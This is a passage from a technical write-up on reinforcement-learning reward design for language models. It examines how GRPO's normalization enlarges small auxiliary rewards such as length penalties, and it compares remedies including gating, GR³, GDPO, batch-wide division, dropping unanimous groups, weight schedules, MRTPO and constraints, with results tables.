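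This gate has drawbacks too. It exempts failed rollouts from penalties, so a wrong answer after ten repeated searches gets no penalty for the repetition. And if F1 is near zero on almost every rollout, the auxiliary terms have almost no influence. For such tasks, Verma recommends supervised fine-tuning, partial credit or easier problems first.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Li and colleagues generalize gating by multiplying the task reward by a factor that shrinks with length. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), uses

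R · S, where S = 1 / (1 + α ℓ/L)

Here ℓ is the response's length and L is the average length in its group. With α at 0.33, the value used for mathematics and code, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%.

They compare the two designs in a pair of propositions about the advantage before division. Adding a length term gives

(R − mean(R)) + λ(S − mean(S))

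so a difference in length counts equally for good and bad responses. Multiplying gives

R(S − mean(S)) + mean(S)(R − mean(R)) − Cov(R, S)

so a difference in length counts five times as much for a response that scores 1.0 as for one that scores 0.2. Li and colleagues conclude that multiplying keeps length control weak until the policy does well.

GRPO's division can undo this protection. If every response in a group scores 0.2, the last two terms of the second expression are zero, and dividing by the standard deviation gives

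0.2(S − mean(S)) / (0.2 std(S)) = (S − mean(S)) / std(S)

The 0.2 cancels just as λ did, so length alone determines which answers are reinforced, whether the answers in a group are all perfect or all equally mediocre. The exception is a group in which every answer scores exactly zero, which produces no update.

Li and colleagues show that multiplying is equivalent to gating when rewards are 0 or 1. The advantage of multiplying is in graded rewards, where a gate needs an arbitrary threshold. Every threshold they tried in chat training led to lower task reward than GRPO and to shorter responses than the original model's.

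Li and colleagues require that a response with the group's highest score and average length not get a negative advantage, and they pick the largest α that meets this condition in nearly every group during a short trial. The condition always fails in an all-correct group unless all the lengths are equal, because the factor S falls steeply at first and then flattens, so its average over responses of different lengths is higher than its value at the average length. They therefore drop these groups from training.

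Here are some of their results, with scores and tokens listed for the original model, GRPO and GR³:

| Model and test | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2025 | 39.4 / 44.7 / 46.9 | 14,032 / 12,540 / 8,582 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, MATH-500 | 92.1 / 92.1 / 94.0 | 3,994 / 5,006 / 1,764 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, LiveCodeBench | 37.7 / 42.4 / 41.6 | 11,496 / 10,956 / 7,504 |
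| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard (chat) | 77.2 / 90.6 / 92.8 | 1,171 / 2,343 / 1,178 |

GR³ shortened responses a great deal with little or no loss of accuracy. In a separate comparison, adding a length term lowered the task reward at every λ tested, while multiplying by a length term did not. GR³ also drops all-correct groups, so the scores in the table do not show how much of the benefit comes from multiplying.

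For chat, α was only 0.00133, so doubling a response from average length reduced its reward by only 0.13%. That was enough to prevent the doubling in length that GRPO produced. The task reward was a sigmoid of the response's margin over a reference answer, which flattens as responses improve. Reward differences due to quality would then shrink within a group, and the division would enlarge the length term. Response length rose and then fell during training, as expected if this explanation is right. The enlarged term did no visible harm here.

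Multiplying also requires a reward that is never negative. On a scale from −3 to 3, the worst response would score −2.26 at average length and −1.81 at twice the average length, so a bad response would score higher for being longer.

### Normalizing each reward separately

GDPO changes the order of operations. Instead of normalizing the sum of the rewards, it normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

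A = w₁ (r₁ − mean(r₁)) / std(r₁) + w₂ (r₂ − mean(r₂)) / std(r₂)

The last step subtracts the mean of A over the whole batch and divides by its standard deviation, so that advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues explain the motivation with two rollouts and two rewards of 0 or 1. Suppose one rollout earns nothing. The other might earn one reward or both, and GRPO can't distinguish the two cases:

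| Totals in the group | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

Liu and colleagues are mistaken in another example, where they write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages. Three rollouts earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does the same, because its two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel.

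GDPO outperformed GRPO in most of the experiments. On tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. In mathematics, GDPO scored 2.3 to 6.3 points higher than GRPO on AIME for three models. All three were still less accurate than before training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 63.7% to 56.9%. GDPO also enforced the length limit more strictly than GRPO, so it did not keep the effect of the length reward small. However, the two rewards had equal weights, so the length reward was not a small term to begin with.

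When each reward is normalized separately, a small weight keeps its term small only if it is applied after normalization. If the weight multiplies the reward first, dividing by that reward's standard deviation cancels the weight in every group, not only in unanimous ones. The formula above applies the weight afterward, so a length term with a weight of 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.01 in every group, compared with 1 for correctness in mixed groups. At 95% accuracy, the length term's share of the signal falls from 66% under GRPO to about 0.03%.

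Even then, separate normalization can enlarge a small term, because it gives each reward the same spread however little it varies. In the group of eight correct answers between 900 and 1,250 tokens, a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.0011. GDPO with a weight of 0.01 raises that to 0.01, about nine times as much. If the lengths ran from 900 to 907 tokens, GDPO would enlarge the differences more than 400 times, so the pressure from the term does not fade as the policy comes to satisfy it.

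### Evidence against separate normalization

In the Dark Room experiments, Wang tested a version of this idea. The software normalized the prediction reward on its own and capped its contribution to the advantage at 0.1. The agent did not collapse, but its success rate suffered. These are the results on 140 games:

| Training | With prediction reward | Same normalization, no prediction reward |
|---|---|---|
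| Separate normalization, first seed | 27.9% | 42.9% |
| Separate normalization, second seed | 32.1% | 40.7% |
| No division | 52.9% | 57.9% |

The average loss with separate normalization was 11.8 points, just under three standard errors before allowing for differences between training runs. Without the division, the loss was 5 points, which could easily be chance.

The auxiliary push did more damage with separate normalization, even though it was smaller. Wang measured contributions of 0.066 to 0.077 with separate normalization and up to 0.098 without the division. Wang's explanation is that separate normalization stretches even tiny differences in prediction accuracy to the same fixed size, while without the division the push shrinks as the differences do. The training-time results were less consistent, with the second seed scoring 42.2%, slightly above its baseline.

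Verma also tried normalizing each reward separately for the search agent, using a method called GDPO that is separate from Nvidia's method of the same name. The first of four versions used the five original terms, and later ones added terms for search strategy, a gate and a budget. All four failed to match the gated sum. One crashed, one ran out of memory around step 213, and one had learned nothing by about step 250.

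Verma blames correlation between the terms. An agent that searches more finds better evidence but is also penalized more, so the terms conflict. A plain sum contains the same conflicts, though. Dilution is a simpler explanation, which Verma's notes also mention. With five uncorrelated, equally weighted terms, correctness supplies only a fifth of the signal in groups where all five vary, and none in groups where only the other four vary. Verma's evidence is weaker than Wang's because the crash and the memory failure show little about the method.

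### Removing the division

The most direct fix is to skip the division, so that differences in reward keep the size the designer gave them. This worked for the Dark Room agent, but in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the model trained this way produced the correct format 0% of the time.

In both experiments, the arithmetic kept the less variable term small. That term rewarded a useless behavior in the Dark Room and, in tool calling, a format that the designers required but the untrained model rarely produced.

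*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same imbalance in training on a similar task. The correctness reward rose early with every method compared, while the format reward was harder to learn, although format is often the easiest term.

A designer who removes the division therefore has to choose the scale of each reward deliberately. Scoring correctness from 0 to 1 instead of −3 to 3, or giving format a larger weight, might have been enough in the tool-calling experiment, but Liu and colleagues did not report trying either. Removing the division lowered accuracy only slightly in that experiment, from 30.2% under GRPO to 29.3%.

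The Dark Room results also suggest that the division can do harm even when there is no auxiliary reward. With no prediction reward, Wang's agent solved 57.9% of the 140 games in the only run without the division, compared with an average of 44.1% in the three baseline runs with it.

### Dividing by the spread of the whole batch

Some methods subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the batch:

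A = (R − group mean) / batch standard deviation

Every group in the batch shares the same divisor, which leaves the relative sizes of reward differences unchanged. A difference of 0.0035 from length therefore stays tiny beside a difference of 1 from correctness, even if the two occur in different groups. REINFORCE++, which uses this kind of divisor, did not fail under the Dark Room reward, and the DLER recipe for shorter reasoning also includes it.

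Bian and colleagues compared the two divisors while training a model to reason briefly. When they divided by the group's own spread, the largest advantage was 3.75, the value a single correct answer in a group of 16 receives. When they divided by the batch's spread, it was 1.88. The two runs earned similar rewards until about step 280, when the reward dropped sharply in the run that used the group's spread.

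This ablation supports batch-wide division by showing that group-wide division can overweight rare successes. It does not show that batch-wide division controls a small auxiliary reward, because the reward was 1 for a correct answer within a length limit and 0 otherwise, with no separate length term to enlarge.

Dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation fails to keep the length penalty small when every answer in the batch gets the same correctness reward. If the policy answers every prompt correctly, only the length penalty varies, so the standard deviation shrinks to match it and the division scales the penalty back up to full size. A few wrong answers are enough to prevent this, since the standard deviation is still about 0.1 at 99% accuracy.

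### Dropping unanimous groups

A small term can take over when every rollout in a group gets the same main reward, and filtering out such groups prevents this. GR³ drops all-correct groups for this reason. Bian and colleagues drop both all-correct and all-fail groups, but with their reward these groups produce no update anyway, so the filter mainly keeps the batch informative.

The filter has to check the main reward, since a length penalty makes the total vary in almost every group.

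Discarding data hurts performance, but perhaps by less than the ten-point gap that Wang saw during training. On the 140-game evaluation, the filtered run scored 40.7%, about two points below the baseline's 42.9%.

Filtering also removes the easy prompts on which the designer most wants shorter answers, and a tiny length penalty has almost no effect on the groups that remain. A designer who still wants brevity needs a larger term, such as the factor in GR³, which can change a reward by tens of percent.

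For a length penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, with groups of eight and 95% accuracy, the remedies so far give these shares of the signal:

| Method | Length term's share |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66% |
| GRPO with a gate | About 66% |
| Separate normalization, weight applied before | 75% |
| Separate normalization, weight applied after | 0.03% |
| No division, or batch-wide division | 0.003% |
| GRPO with unanimous groups dropped | 0.001% |

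These figures measure only the size of the term's contribution. Even a term with a tiny share can change the policy if training is long and no KL penalty counteracts it.

### Lowering the weight over time

Designers who want an auxiliary reward only at the start of training can lower its weight to zero on a schedule, as Kimi K2.5's developers did.

Under GRPO, gradually lowering an auxiliary term's weight weakens its effect less gradually than the schedule suggests. When every response in a group gets the same main reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the auxiliary weight until that weight is almost zero. A term at 10% of its original weight can therefore affect the update as much as it did at the start. The schedule acts more like a switch, so the step at which the weight reaches zero matters more than how it gets there.

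Wang's two schedules in the Dark Room experiments fit this account. They followed the same curve at different speeds, and only the one that reached zero while success was still rising prevented collapse. However, a designer can identify this safe window only in hindsight.

Other methods adjust the weights automatically according to how training is going. Zhai and colleagues added one of these, SAW, to Nvidia's GDPO and tested the combination on writing database queries. Adding SAW lowered average accuracy from 67.3% to 65.9% with a 3-billion-parameter model and raised it from 71.6% to 72.2% with a 7-billion-parameter model.

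### Assigning credit to the relevant tokens

All the methods above give every token in a response the same advantage, so a reward for good formatting can also reinforce wrong reasoning. Zhai and colleagues address this with MRTPO, a method that estimates which tokens each reward depends on.

The method uses the information behind each reward, such as the required format, a database error or a reference answer. After sampling a response, the software runs the policy over the same text twice, with and without that information in the prompt. At each token it measures how much the policy's prediction changes, a distance q between 0 and 1. The token's share of that reward's advantage is then

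w = (1 − β) + β q / (average q)

With β at 0.5, the value in the main experiments, a token with four times the average distance gets a weight of 2.5, and one whose prediction does not change gets 0.5. The weights average 1 over the response.

Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO with Nvidia's GDPO on three kinds of task. On database queries, average accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.6% with the smaller model and from 71.6% to 73.2% with the larger one. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar instructions, the gains were 2.4 and 3.2 points. In tool calling, the main benefit was faster learning. After 10 training steps, MRTPO produced the correct format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for GDPO and 4% for GRPO, though its final accuracy was similar to GDPO's.

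Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response lowered accuracy on database queries to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO, so the gain came from assigning credit to the right tokens. The extra passes made each training step 10% to 20% longer.

MRTPO preserves each reward's average advantage over the response, so a term that supplies 66% of the signal under uniform credit is just as large under MRTPO. It does limit the damage to unrelated behavior, although half of each advantage is still spread evenly across the tokens. Zhai and colleagues also note that it can't localize a length reward, because no particular token makes a response too long.

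Moving the credit can have side effects. When the smaller model wrote queries, its responses were 40% shorter than under GDPO, although no reward depended on length. The paper's explanation is that reasoning with no effect on the query received less of the reward for a correct result.

### Constraints instead of fixed weights

A fixed weight keeps rewarding shorter answers even after they are short enough. A constraint states the limit instead, for example that responses should average at most 2,000 tokens. Training then adjusts the penalty's weight μ after each batch:

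μ ← max(0, μ + η(average length − 2,000))

where η is a small step size. The weight rises while responses are too long, falls when they are short enough, and stops at zero.

The designer can also make accuracy the constraint, shortening responses as long as accuracy stays above a floor. ACOER is a loose version of this, since it lowers the length bonus when accuracy drops. An accuracy floor protects accuracy more directly than a length budget does, because a policy can meet an average budget by cutting reasoning it needs on hard problems.

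GRPO's division interferes here as well. When every answer in a group is correct, the penalty keeps nearly its full strength until μ is very close to zero, so small adjustments to μ have little effect and the policy can overshoot the limit. Constraints should therefore work better without group-wide division, but this prediction comes from the algebra and needs a direct test.

### Remedies against failure mechanisms

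The table covers four ways a small term can gain too much influence. "Separate normalization" means the designer applies the weights after normalizing.

| Remedy | Enlargement in all-correct groups | Enlargement in all-fail groups | Easy points for wrong answers | Pressure that never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gating | Remains | Stopped | Stopped | Remains |
| Multiplying | Remains | Stopped if every score is zero | Reduced | Remains |
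| Separate normalization | Stopped for small weights | Stopped for small weights | Remains | Remains |
| No division | Stopped | Stopped | Remains | Remains |
| Batch-wide division | Stopped unless the whole batch is unanimous | Stopped unless the whole batch is unanimous | Remains | Remains |
| Dropping unanimous groups | Stopped | Stopped | Remains | Remains |
| Lowering the weight to zero | Remains until the weight is near zero | Remains until the weight is near zero | Remains until the weight is near zero | Stopped |
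| Credit to relevant tokens | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Constraint | Remains until the weight is near zero | Remains until the weight is near zero | Depends on the constraint | Stopped once the limit is met |
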